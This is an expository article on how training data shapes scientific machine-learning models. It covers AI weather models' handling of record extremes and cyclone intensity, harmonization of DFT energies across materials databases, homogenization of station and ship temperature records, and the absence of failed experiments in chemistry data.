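Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a "structural extrapolation problem". Two groups disputed this in October 2026. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out that the tested models were trained to minimize squared error and so predict an average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect forecast of that average will underestimate the severity of days selected because they turned out to be extreme.

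The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *Y* be the temperature's departure from normal, and let *f* be the best possible forecast of its average. Suppose that both follow a normal distribution and that *f* accounts for a share *r* of the variance of *Y*. Then, on all the days when the departure turns out to be *y*,

average forecast = *ry*, and average shortfall = (1 − *r*)*y*.

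With *r* at 0.9, the average forecast is 9°C above normal for days that turn out 10°C above normal, and 18°C above normal for days that turn out 20°C above. The shortfall doubles from 1°C to 2°C even though the forecast is as good as a forecast of its kind can be. Error that grows linearly with the size of the extreme is therefore weak evidence that missing data capped the models' forecasts.

The calculation does not explain why HRES fell short by less, because a single simulation picked at random from an equally well-informed set would also average *ry* on those days. The data used for scoring explain part of the difference. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the ERA5-trained models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the current atmosphere from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored the two-day forecasts for 2020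 on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi all beat HRES on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, but HRES beat all three when it was the operational analysis. HRES did better on the strength of observed wind records with either reference, so Zhang and colleagues' result is most secure for wind.

There is further evidence that missing data is not the whole explanation. According to Zhang and colleagues' methods, developers had given operational GraphCast extra training on operational analyses from 2016–2021, so its training data included the records from 2020, the test year. HRES still forecast those records better than GraphCast did.

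A model can avoid averaging by issuing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that spans the possible outcomes. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher outside Zhang's team, says the tested models belong to an older generation without this ability. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. On a measure that covers both the chance of a heat record and its size, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better two days ahead and 2–10% better ten days ahead. Results for wind were mixed. The gains don't always mean better forecasts of the records themselves. For Google's WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the two-day improvement at the record threshold came from cases in which no record was broken.

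Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, counted a heat record as missed if it was hotter than every forecast in an ensemble. Depending on lead time, the physics-based ensemble missed 39–45% of the heat records in 2022, and the AI model WeatherNext 2 missed 9–17%. A standard statistical correction cut the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, which suggests that much of the gap arose because the ensemble was too narrow or too cool. The AI models still did better than the corrected ensemble on scores that also penalise false alarms. Neither kind of model was reliable when tested against readings from 5,778 weather stations, where the AI models missed 50–52% of records and the uncorrected physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%.

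The choice of dataset also determines which events count as records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Adjustments to old temperature readings can also change the threshold for a record.

Messori and colleagues still judge physics-based models to be generally better at forecasting records, but their formal review includes only peer-reviewed studies, which excludes both October papers. For heat, the newer evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that AI models can't forecast beyond a local record. This is consistent with the FourCastNet experiment because Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from the entire globe, whereas a local heat record often resembles weather the model has learned from elsewhere.

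### Good tracks and weak winds

Chalumeau and colleagues tested three recent ensemble models on 178 tropical cyclones whose sustained winds reached at least 64 knots (119 km/h). They used GenCast and FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5, for the 125 storms from 2021–2023. For the 53 storms from 2025, they used FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, and an operational version of GenCast. Developers had fine-tuned (further trained) these two on ECMWF's operational analyses.

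The track score measures how much probability an ensemble gives to the place where the storm was. The researchers could calculate it only for storms that appeared in enough forecasts, which left 41 from 2025. FGN scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of them, and GenCast did so on 78%. In the earlier period, GenCast beat the ECMWF ensemble on 68% of 106 storms, and FourCastNet 3 did so on 58%.

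This success is compatible with FourCastNet's failure. Developers had not removed strong cyclones from the newer models' training data. Cyclone tracks also depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are common in any training set. Removing strong storms from FourCastNet's training data made its intensity forecasts worse, but it still predicted tracks about as well as the versions trained on everything.

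The newer models still forecast storm intensity poorly. In 2025, FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the average error of the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10%. The AI ensembles were also poorly calibrated, with forecasts so close together that the actual wind exceeded all of them more often than it should have. The models did keep a realistic relationship between pressure and wind. Lower pressure went with stronger wind almost as closely in GenCast and FGN as in the operational analysis, with rank correlations of −0.84 and −0.83, compared with −0.88.

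### How ERA5's weak winds reach the models

Part of the weakness was already in the training data. Chalumeau and colleagues note that ERA5 underestimates the maximum winds of tropical cyclones. Its pressures are also too high. Sun and colleagues report that storms observers rated as Category 5 have an average central pressure above 970 hPa in ERA5, whereas older versions of the hurricane scale put Category 5 below 920 hPa. A coarse grid is one reason, as it was for the storm Lothar.

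A model then learns this bias because its training loss measures error against ERA5. Testing the model against ERA5 can't reveal the bias, and it can make a better forecast look worse. When Chalumeau and colleagues scored the physics-based ensemble against ERA5, its winds appeared too strong, which they attribute to ERA5's own bias. The storms remain in the data at reduced strength, which makes the problem harder to notice than if they were missing.

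Fine-tuning on operational analyses, which contain stronger storms than ERA5, has removed only part of the bias. For 2025, peak winds were strongest in the operational analysis and weakest in ERA5, with FGN and GenCast in between. The two models' overall distributions of wind and pressure remained closer to ERA5 than to the operational analyses used to fine-tune them. In the finer details of the weather map, however, both models resembled the operational analysis more than ERA5.

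Wessel and colleagues found clearer signs of change in the temperature forecasts. Models fine-tuned on operational analyses reproduced those analyses' detailed temperature patterns over mountains, but lost most of their advantage there when scored against ERA5. Fine-tuning may correct temperatures over mountains better than it corrects intense cyclones because mountains appear on every map and intense cyclones on relatively few.

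Chalumeau and colleagues do not claim that ERA5 caused the remaining weakness. The two parts of their study used different storms and different versions of the models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Isolating it would require running the same model on the same storms before and after fine-tuning. Some newer models avoid reanalysis bias by training directly on observations.

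### Adding storms that never happened

Giving strong storms more weight in the loss can help a model learn from a few examples, but not if the training data contains none. Several groups are therefore working on ways to generate artificial examples of extremes.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, search for a small change to the starting conditions of an ordinary hurricane that would have made it exceptional. They run a two-day forecast of Hurricane Fiona with NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a learned component. They then score the forecast by how far it falls short of a very intense storm at a chosen point off the US east coast, plus a penalty for altering the starting conditions. Because the model is differentiable, they can calculate how each starting value affects the score, adjust the values slightly and run the forecast again. After 1,000 rounds, Fiona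 turned west, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012, and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa in Sandy itself. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced a comparable storm.

The method produces extremes efficiently but doesn't estimate how likely they are, which matters for training. If a model couldn't tell the two starting maps of Fiona apart, and a developer gave the real and synthetic versions equal weight, training on squared error would pull the forecast pressure to about 948 hPa, far too low for the usual outcome and too high for the rare one. The version of NeuralGCM used in the search also has a grid too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, which Hakim and Agrawal call a major weakness.

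*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for simulating extremes and estimating their probabilities. The researchers run 400 simulations of a summer with PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. At intervals, a fast AI model estimates which simulations are heading towards a heatwave. The method copies the promising ones, stops some of the others and accounts for these changes when calculating probabilities. For heatwaves over France and the US Midwest, it gave accurate frequencies for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, with as little as a hundredth of the usual computation. The AI model was good enough to guide the simulations, but on its own, after training on 100 years of PlaSim data, it got the frequencies wrong even for events that recur every few decades. Lancelin and colleagues propose using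 the resulting heatwaves as training data, though they don't address how closely PlaSim's extremes match real ones.

A purely learned generator might also go beyond its data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a rainstorm model trained without the 96 most extreme storms, including Hurricane Harvey. Its developers then gave it the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and a signal to produce an extreme one. Many of the generated storms were as extreme as those withheld. This result is more hopeful than FourCastNet's, but the task was easier in one respect. The developers defined extremes by combinations of duration and peak intensity, so StormGen may have needed only to combine the duration of one training storm with the intensity of another.

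Zhang and colleagues cite the FourCastNet experiment as a sign that adding extremes to the training data can work, since the models trained with strong cyclones did much better. But those cyclones were real ones from ERA5. Messori and colleagues list training on simulations of warmer climates among the remedies that remain largely untested. A direct test would be to add synthetic cyclones to the FourCastNet training set that lacks strong cyclones, then repeat the forecasts of the 20 real storms.

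## What is lost when measurements from different sources are put on one scale?

Curation also changes the records it keeps. Before anyone can train a model on data from several databases, laboratories or weather stations, someone has to put the numbers on a common scale, which is called harmonization. It covers three operations. Converting units is exact and reversible. Correcting for method means estimating how much two ways of measuring or calculating the same quantity disagree. Adjusting for a change of instrument or site means estimating, for example, how a weather station's temperature readings shifted when its thermometer was replaced or moved. The last two can be wrong, and a correction that suits one use of the data can harm another.

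### Unit errors that pass a range check

Reference tables give the formation energy of silver chloride, its energy relative to the pure elements, as about −127 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol). Dividing by 96.485 converts this to −1.32 eV per AgCl unit. Materials databases usually store energies per atom, which here means −0.66 eV. If someone forgets to divide by two, the resulting −1.32 eV per atom is ordinary enough to pass a range check that rejects anything below −5. Forgetting to divide by five for iron oxide, Fe₂O₃, gives −8.54 eV instead of −1.71, which the check catches. The remaining errors are therefore mostly in compounds with small formulas, and a model trained on the data would learn that such compounds are more strongly bound than they are.

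The two units, kJ/mol and meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, are just as easy to confuse. The Materials Project's *Anion and GGA/GGA+U Mixing*, a documentation page from one of the largest databases of calculated materials, gives a typical error of 14 kJ/mol for one kind of energy and 24 meV per atom for another. The first error is six times the second, even though its number is smaller, because 14 kJ/mol equals 145 meV per atom.

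Chemists have documented unit errors in ChEMBL, a public database of how strongly drug-like molecules act on proteins. In *The Experimental Uncertainty of Heterogeneous Public Ki Data*, Kramer and colleagues (2012) looked for repeat measurements that differed by a factor of exactly a thousand or a million, a sign that someone had recorded the wrong unit, such as micromolar instead of nanomolar. Real binding strengths span many powers of ten, so a range check would miss most of these errors. Models are usually trained to predict the base-10 logarithm of binding strength, which turns a thousandfold error into an error of 3 units. If ordinary measurements are off by about half a unit, one such record adds as much squared error as 36 ordinary ones.

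### Why energies from different methods cannot be pooled

DFT needs an approximation for how electrons interact, called a functional. Most large databases use one called PBE. A newer one, r²SCAN, is usually more accurate but takes several times as much computing. The two set the zero of energy differently. *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports shifts of up to 70 eV per atom between total energies for the same materials, far larger than the error of about 0.03 eV in models trained on such data. Only differences in energy affect how a material behaves, so the shifts have no physical meaning, but a model trained on total energies still has to fit them.

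Formation energies remove most of the problem, since subtracting the energies of the elements cancels the arbitrary zero. But *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (2026) matched 380,190 structures calculated with both functionals and found that the two sets of formation energies still differed substantially, although they were strongly correlated.

PBE also spreads electrons out too much in compounds such as iron oxide, where they should stay close to the metal atoms. The usual remedy, the Hubbard *U* correction, adds an energy penalty of (*U*/2)*λ*(1 − *λ*) for each affected orbital, where *λ* is the fraction of the orbital that is occupied. The penalty is zero for a full or empty orbital and positive in between, so it pushes electrons to settle in one place. The correction works badly in pure metals, where electrons do spread out. The Materials Project therefore applies it to eight metals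 (vanadium, chromium, manganese, iron, cobalt, nickel, molybdenum and tungsten) only when oxygen or fluorine is present.

This leaves two energy scales in one database. To join them, the Materials Project adds a fixed amount of energy for each atom of certain kinds. Wang, Kingsbury and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for quantifying uncertainty in DFT energy corrections*, fitted these amounts to measured formation energies for 222 compounds. Each iron atom in an oxide gets −2.256 eV and each oxygen atom −0.687 eV. For Fe₂O₃ the total is −6.57 eV, or −1.31 eV per atom, about three-quarters of the measured formation energy. Much of the correction cancels the penalty that *U* added. With the corrections, the average error over the 222 compounds was 51 meV per atom, compared with 175–450 meV for uncorrected energies in earlier work.

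Adding r²SCAN results to PBE data can also make the dataset worse, even when the new values are more accurate. For tin dibromide, PBE gives a formation energy of −1.14 eV per atom and r²SCAN gives −0.83, which is much closer to experiment. But replacing only that value and leaving the rest of the tin–bromine system in PBE makes the compound wrongly appear unstable. The Materials Project's *GGA/GGA+U/r2SCAN Mixing* sets out two rules to prevent this. Until every compound that is stable in PBE has an r²SCAN calculation, the new results may only adjust energy differences between crystal forms of the same composition. Once they all have one, the whole comparison moves to r²SCAN.

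### How 20 meV can decide whether a compound is stable

A compound counts as stable if no combination of other materials with the same overall composition has lower energy. Suppose a compound AB has a formation energy of −400 meV per atom, measured relative to the pure elements A and B. A second compound, A₃B, must then be compared with a mixture that has half its atoms in AB and half in pure A, which has an energy of −200 meV per atom. If A₃B has a formation energy of −210 meV per atom, it is stable by 10 meV. If that energy were 20 meV higher, A₃B would be unstable by 10 meV, although its formation energy would have changed by less than a tenth.

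Some errors cancel in this comparison. If a method overestimates the energy of every B atom by 40 meV wherever the atom sits, the energies of A₃B and its rival mixture both rise by 10 meV per atom, and the result doesn't change. The comparison can go wrong when the error depends on what surrounds the atom, or when the energies of the compound and its rivals come from different methods.

Errors of this size are routine. The Materials Project puts the typical error at about 24 meV per atom even for reactions between similar oxides, where much of the error cancels. The fitted corrections add their own uncertainty. Wang and colleagues found that about half of the corrected compositions that PBE places within 5 meV of stability could be stable once that uncertainty is included. One is scandium tungstate. Experiments show that it is stable, but the database placed it 7 meV on the unstable side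 of the threshold, with an uncertainty of 7 meV.

The choice of functional changes many more stability verdicts. GNoME is a collection of crystals that Google DeepMind predicted to be stable, using settings like those of the Materials Project. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, examined 139,541 of them for which DeepMind had also released r²SCAN results. About 13% were unstable under r²SCAN. Among compounds of four elements, the share ranged from 4% for alloys without rare earths or iron-series metals to 31% for one group of oxides. The verdict changed for 43% of all the materials containing iron.

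These figures measure how often two procedures disagree, not which is right. r²SCAN is the more accurate functional overall, but Aduru cites earlier tests in which it and PBE did about equally well on alloys. DeepMind chose which crystals to recalculate, so the 13% figure may not hold for the whole collection. The disagreement still matters for training because it varies with the chemistry. Models trained on PBE labels will differ from those trained on r²SCAN labels in which iron compounds they predict can exist.

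### How a database rule became a false force

The rule about *U* was set long before anyone trained large interatomic potentials, so nobody could have foreseen its effect on them. For example, a slab of 72 chromium atoms contains no oxygen, so the database calculates it without *U*. If the same simulation box also holds an oxygen molecule floating some distance from the slab, the database applies *U* to all 72 chromium atoms, and the energy jumps. An interatomic potential depends only on neighbours within a few ångströms, so it can reproduce the jump only by raising the energy as oxygen comes near.

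In *Better without U*, Warford, Thiemann and Csányi (2026) tested whether models do this. They compared three versions of one potential, MACE, trained on the same structures with different energies: the raw values, the values with the Materials Project's corrections, and values with a new correction. For the new correction, they found the shift per metal atom that best matched the energies of 25,094 structures calculated both with and without *U*. They then placed an oxygen atom above the surfaces of 54 elements and compared each model's binding energy with a direct PBE calculation.

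The model trained on raw energies underestimated how strongly oxygen binds to all eight affected metals, and for seven of them it predicted a barrier that does not exist. The Materials Project's corrections removed the barriers but left sizeable errors. The new correction cut the average error on those metals to less than half that of the Materials Project's version, although one false barrier remained, on manganese. Only the harmonization of the training data differed, so the comparison shows that harmonization can remove false predictions from a model.

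More data did not help. A MACE model trained on OMat24, which is over 60 times larger and follows the same rule, predicted that oxygen would not bind to any of the eight metals. Warford and colleagues link this to OMat24's many structures with little oxygen, in which metal atoms receive the *U* penalty even though the nearest oxygen is far away. In simulations with this model, layers of iron and iron oxide drifted apart, whereas palladium and aluminium, which never receive *U*, stayed attached to their oxides. The model's learned preference for keeping certain metals and oxygen apart comes from the convention for applying *U* in its training data.

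Standard tests did little to reveal the problem. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on OMat24 took the top places on Matbench Discovery, a public ranking of how well models predict stability. But the ranking's reference energies come from the same mixture of calculations, and one of the leading models, eSEN, predicted strong repulsion when Warford and colleagues moved a fluorine atom towards iron.

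The corrections performed differently because they had different purposes. Wang and colleagues fitted theirs to measured formation energies so that it would rank compounds correctly by stability. Warford and colleagues wanted energy to change smoothly as atoms move. Their newer correction had an advantage in this test because both the fit and the test used PBE as the standard. It wasn't meant to match experiments, so someone who wants to predict which compounds are stable may still prefer the older one. When a database publishes only one corrected energy, its maintainers have chosen the correction for every user.

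### Aligning the zero before training

Developers often train a model on plentiful PBE data first and then continue on a smaller set from a better functional. Huang and colleagues tested how much the functionals' different energy zeros matter in this transfer, using about 240,000 r²SCAN structures and a potential called CHGNet. Some runs kept the elemental reference energies that the model had learned from PBE, one let training adjust them gradually, and one replaced them with r²SCAN values before training continued.

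| Training on r²SCAN data | Energy error (meV/atom) | Error in stability (meV/atom) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no PBE data | 27 | 37 | 45 |
| After PBE, old references kept | 26 | 39 | 52 |
| After PBE, references adjusted in training | 26 | 41 | 54 |
| After PBE, references replaced first | 17 | 24 | 38 |

Without the replacement, the PBE data gave almost no benefit for energies and made the forces worse. The large energy shifts caused large changes to the model's weights at the start of training, which probably destroyed some of what it had learned. With the replacement, 1,000 r²SCAN structures gave a better model than 10,000 did from scratch. The case for harmonization is unusually clear here because it removed only an arbitrary constant for each element.

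Going further requires an assumption about chemistry. Shiota, Ishihara and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Multi-Domain, -Fidelity Data*, wanted to merge a collection of molecules with a collection of crystals that used a different method. Their conversion has two steps. They first replace the energies of isolated atoms in one method with those of the other. Then they multiply the energy that binds the atoms together by a single factor *a*:

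converted energy = sum of isolated-atom energies in the target method − *a* × binding energy in the original method.

On about 143,000 small molecules calculated with both methods, the typical mismatch fell from 11,156 eV to 4.2 eV after the first step and to 0.84 eV after the second. For an 18-atom molecule, 0.84 eV is still 47 meV per atom. A single factor can't account for how the two methods disagree about particular kinds of bond, so those disagreements stay in the merged data and look like real chemical differences.

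The model trained on the merged data still did well. Across 10,073 organic reactions, the larger version's average error for the energy barrier was 0.40 eV, compared with 0.71 eV for a model trained on molecules alone and 0.94 eV for one trained on crystals alone. It predicted the spacing of atoms in crystals about as well as the crystal models did. Shiota and colleagues did not train a model on the merged data without the conversion, so the comparison shows that merging helped but not how much of the gain came from aligning the energies.

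### What merged databases keep and discard

Most people who build merged datasets have concluded that some calculations should be kept separate. Siron, Djafar and colleagues (2025) combined three databases, the Materials Project, OQMD and Alexandria, into *LeMat-Bulk*, a set of 5.34 million materials. They compared the settings used for each calculation and moved about 520,000 incompatible entries into a separate subset. Each entry lists its functional, whether it is compatible, and an identifier showing its source.

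They could check the decision because many materials appear more than once. Among pairs of matching entries that they judged compatible, 1% differed by more than 250 meV per atom, compared with more than 10% of pairs that combined a compatible entry with an incompatible one. Many of these mixed pairs still agreed closely, so the filter may be stricter than it needs to be.

Harmonizing data by strict exclusion is a form of selection, because the excluded entries are not a random sample. Most come from OQMD, and the rules drop its materials containing titanium, calcium or any of eight other elements, along with its oxides of iron, nickel, copper and several more. This leaves less data in the same part of chemistry where methods disagree most, although the other databases fill some of the gap.

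Removing duplicates discards information too. In the version without duplicates, Siron and colleagues keep only the lowest energy for each material. This is reasonable because a higher energy often means that a calculation stopped before the atoms had settled. When they recalculated 35 pairs that differed by more than 5 eV, the average gap fell from 10 eV to 0.07 eV. But the gap between two entries is the best evidence of how uncertain each one is. Comparing duplicates had revealed nine OQMD entries with impossible energies, and nobody could repeat that check on the shortened list.

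Other groups avoid mixing from the start. *A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials* (2025) describes MatPES, a dataset that keeps PBE and r²SCAN calculations in separate subsets. Warford and colleagues note that MatPES also leaves out the *U* correction altogether. Of the models in their oxygen test, the one fine-tuned on MatPES's PBE data did best on the affected metals. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026) also reports separate datasets, for a commercial potential. Its r²SCAN set covers 70 elements and the older PBE sets cover 96, so the cleaner scale currently leaves out some elements that PBE covers.

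Even small differences in calculation settings can change the computed energies. Barroso-Luque and colleagues recalculated 423 Materials Project compounds with OMat24's slightly newer settings, fitted corrections in the same way, and still found an average difference of 13.5 meV per atom. The largest differences were in magnetic compounds. OMat24 starts every calculation with the atoms' magnetic moments pointing the same way, whereas the Materials Project sometimes starts from an alternating pattern with lower energy. Both databases would label the result PBE, so a label that names only the functional would not distinguish them.

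### Thermometers that moved

Climate scientists face this problem when they compare readings from the same weather station over time. A station may keep its name for a century even though its thermometer moves from a roof to an airfield, its shelter changes and its observer starts reading at a different hour. If a move in 1950 made the readings 0.8°C cooler and the local climate warmed by 1.0°C over the century, the raw record shows only 0.2°C of warming.

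NOAA corrects such records with the method that Menne and Williams (2009) described in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*. It works in four steps:

1. For each station, software selects neighbours whose temperatures rise and fall with it, and subtracts one monthly record from the other. Weather common to both cancels.
2. It searches each series of differences for sudden, lasting jumps.
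3. It works out which station caused each jump. If A minus B and A minus C both drop in 1950 but B minus C does not, the change happened at A. Notes on the station's history help to fix the date.
4. It estimates the size of the jump from several neighbours and shifts A's earlier readings to match the later ones.

There is good evidence that this adjustment removes false trends. Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012) tested it on artificial US records with known errors and found that it moved the trends towards the true ones, though it often corrected too little when most of the errors were in the same direction. Hausfather and colleagues (2016) compared older US stations with a network of reference stations built to avoid moves and changes of instrument. While both networks operated, adjustment brought the older stations' trends closer to those of nearby reference stations.

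The strongest criticism concerns individual stations. O'Neill and colleagues (2022) saved NOAA's adjusted dataset almost daily for ten years and examined stations in 24 European countries. NOAA reruns its adjustment software as new data arrive, and the adjustments to old readings changed from run to run. In the current version of the dataset, 64% of the adjustments appeared in fewer than a quarter of the runs, and only 16% appeared in more than three-quarters. 19% fell within a year of a documented change at the station. They concluded that many of the adjustments may be spurious, although they call the method useful.

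Two facts weaken the broadest interpretation of this result. Station histories are incomplete, so an adjustment without a matching document may still be right. And a jump near the limit of detection can be found in one run and missed in the next without changing a regional average much, because small mistaken adjustments at different stations partly cancel. The tests of trends in the United States support that view, but the reference network covers only recent years and cannot show what happened in Europe in 1920. The method seems reliable for regional trends but much less reliable for the history of a single station.

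A machine-learning model trained station by station would depend on the least reliable part of the adjusted data. It would also miss some real local changes, because the adjustment method assumes that neighbouring stations share any true change in climate. If a valley warms suddenly because farmers stop irrigating it, the software may treat the warming as a fault and remove it. The adjusted record would then make the valley's climate look more like its neighbours' than it is.

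### Buckets and engine rooms

Sailors used to measure the sea's temperature by hauling up a bucket of water and putting a thermometer in it. Evaporation from the sides of canvas buckets cooled the water, so the readings were too low. Later, many ships measured the water drawn in to cool their engines, which tends to give slightly warm readings. As more ships switched to this method, the average reading would have risen even if the ocean had not warmed.

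Researchers estimate how much the water cooled in each kind of bucket and correct for it, but some errors were introduced when the records were digitized. In *Correcting datasets leads to more homogeneous early-twentieth-century sea surface warming*, Chan and colleagues (2019) compared readings that ships from different countries took near each other. Japanese readings from the 1930s were too cold, mainly because the people who digitized them in the 1960s dropped the decimals. If the original readings were in tenths of a degree, this lowers the average by 0.45°C. Each truncated value still looks like a normal sea temperature, so Chan and colleagues could find the fault only because the archive records which collection each reading came from.

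A larger error may remain. Sippel and colleagues (2024), in *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, estimated the global average temperature separately from land stations and from ocean data. The two estimates agree closely in most periods, but from 1900 to 1930 the ocean estimate is about 0.26°C colder. Natural variability in climate models doesn't produce a gap like that, and evidence from coasts and from natural archives of past climate also suggests that the ocean data are too cold. Correcting them would leave total warming since the nineteenth century about the same, but would reduce the warming of the early twentieth century and the swings from one decade to the next.

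Weather models trained on ERA5 data from 1979 onwards are not trained on the years before 1979. A model that learned natural variability from the full record would be, and it would treat a change in measurement as natural variation in the climate.

### What a model cannot learn without the source label

Suppose that a quantity has the true value *f*(*x*) for a material or place *x*, and that source *s* reports it with an offset *b*ₛ. A model trained on squared error, without knowing the source, learns the average of what it sees:

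prediction = *f*(*x*) + Σ *P*(*s* | *x*) *b*ₛ,

where *P*(*s* | *x*) is the share of records for *x* that came from source *s*. If every source covers all materials equally, the second term is the same everywhere and does little harm. Real sources specialise. Say that one database is exact and another reads 20 meV too high, and that the first supplies 90% of the alloys and the second 90% of the oxides. The model will then place oxides 16 meV too high relative to alloys. More data of the same kind won't help, and a test set drawn from the same mixture will show no error.

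A curator can use source labels to estimate the offset between two databases from materials that both contain, but no calculation can separate the offset from the chemistry once the labels are removed. The checks that exposed the faults described in this section all depended on such labels. Siron and colleagues matched entries across databases, Chan and colleagues compared collections of ships' readings, and Sippel and colleagues kept land and ocean data apart. Without the labels, a model also cannot distinguish precise sources from rough ones.

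Labels also matter for later repairs, because corrections change as evidence improves. When Wang and colleagues refitted their corrections, the values for iron, nickel and molybdenum moved by about 0.5 eV per atom from earlier estimates. According to the Materials Project's *Energy Corrections*, releases after October 2022 also contain energies adjusted under the newer scheme that includes r²SCAN. The label "Materials Project energy" is therefore ambiguous unless the dataset also names the release and the scheme.

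Keeping this information takes little effort. The tool that Bluntzer and colleagues built for preparing training data stores the functional, any correction term and the original source with every structure, and each exported record keeps a key to its original entry. Developers can then give the model the source as an input, or at least redo a correction that turns out to be wrong. They must still retrain the model after redoing a correction, because nobody can subtract the old one from its weights.

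## What do models learn when failed experiments are missing?

Harmonization can only help with results that scientists share, and they rarely share failures. Negative results, from experiments that did not give the product or effect sought, usually stay in laboratory notebooks. In a 2016 article from Haverford College, the chemist Alexander Norquist gave the rough example of a paper on five new compounds, which contains five recipes but may draw on a hundred reactions. A model trained on such papers learns only from reactions that worked, even if 95 of the 100 failed.

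### What selecting on success does to an average

Suppose the results of a set of experiments follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and chemists report only those above a cutoff *c*. The same integration that gave the variance after a cut gives the mean of the reported results:

mean above *c* = φ(*c*) / (1 − Φ(*c*)).

With a cutoff of 0, the average of the reports is 0.399/0.5, or 0.80, and their standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.60. Collecting more reports does not help, because their average just gets closer to 0.80. Someone who knew the exact cutoff could allow for it in the loss, but journals don't have an exact cutoff.

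A model learns a separate average for each input, and here selection does something worse than raise everything by the same amount. Say that a reaction has a true average result *m*, that repeated attempts scatter around it with standard deviation 1, and that chemists again report only results above 0. The average reported result is then

*m* + φ(*m*)/Φ(*m*).

A good reaction with *m* = 2 rises only to 2.06. A middling one with *m* = 0 rises to 0.80. A bad one with *m* = −2 rises to 0.37, because only the luckiest 2% of attempts at it are recorded. The true gap between the best and worst reactions is 4, but the reported gap is 1.7. A model trained on these reports will overrate the worst reactions most and have trouble telling a bad reaction from a middling one.

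### Why successes alone can't show where failure begins

Many chemists only want to predict whether a reaction will work at all. A classifier estimates the probability of success, and it usually trains on the same logarithmic loss as a language model. If every training reaction is labelled "success", a model that always predicts success with probability 1 has a loss of zero, the lowest possible. So does a model that predicts failure for some reactions, as long as it gives every recorded reaction a success probability of 1. Training therefore doesn't favor the correct boundary between success and failure over any other boundary outside the recorded reactions. A model that always predicts success, though useless, would score perfectly on a test set drawn from the same record.

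It is tempting to think that the pattern of successes must still contain a clue. If 90 of 100 published reactions use solvent A and 10 use solvent B, surely A is better? Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

P(works | solvent) = P(solvent | works) × P(works) / P(solvent).

Publications show only how often each solvent appears among successful reactions. Calculating how often a solvent works also requires knowing how many times chemists tried it. Suppose the publications report 90 successes with solvent A and 10 with solvent B. If chemists tried A 900 times and B 20 times, A works 10% of the time and B works 50% of the time.

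Some tasks don't require a model to learn the boundary between reactions that work and reactions that fail. Boser, Spies and Glorius (2026) point out in *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that researchers have successfully trained models on published reactions to plan synthetic routes. Such a model has to know which steps can lead to a molecule. Problems arise when someone uses it, or a model trained on recipes mined from papers, to predict how likely a step is to work.

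### The Haverford notebooks

Norquist's laboratory was early in using its own failed experiments to train a model. In 2016 he, Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained one on nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of notebooks, all attempts to grow crystals containing vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic component. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* (2016), they described each reaction by nearly 300 properties and used a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds the best boundary between two classes. They then tried combinations of ingredients that were new to the laboratory. The conditions suggested by the model produced crystals 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those the researchers suggested. The team also turned the model into a flowchart, which indicated that a reaction's outcome depended more than they had expected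 on how easily the charge on the organic component shifts in an electric field.

This comparison was between a model and chemists, so the 11-point lead doesn't show how much the failed experiments contributed. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics* (2021), a talk abstract on this line of work, states that excluding failed experiments makes models overconfident, but gives no figures.

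Another problem with the notebooks was that people had chosen what to try. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied amines, the organic molecules that chemists use as templates for such crystals. Published structures contained 415 different amines, but the 70 most common appeared in 79% of the structures. To test whether the popular amines work better, the researchers ran 548 reactions with randomly chosen acidity and quantities, about ten for each of 55 amines. They got at least one good crystal from 17 of the 27 popular amines and from 21 of the 28 unpopular or unused ones. In these reactions, an amine's popularity did not predict its success, much as in the example of the two solvents.

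They then trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen, nearly all at the same acidity, and another on 370 of the random reactions. Both sets of reactions covered the same 37 amines. They tested the models on 110 new random reactions with 11 amines that neither set contained. The best model trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time, and the best trained on human choices was right 69% of the time. The second score is poor, because 69 of the 110 reactions failed, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time. The difference was larger for the reactions that worked. The model trained on random reactions correctly predicted 85% of them, and the model trained on human choices correctly predicted 46%.

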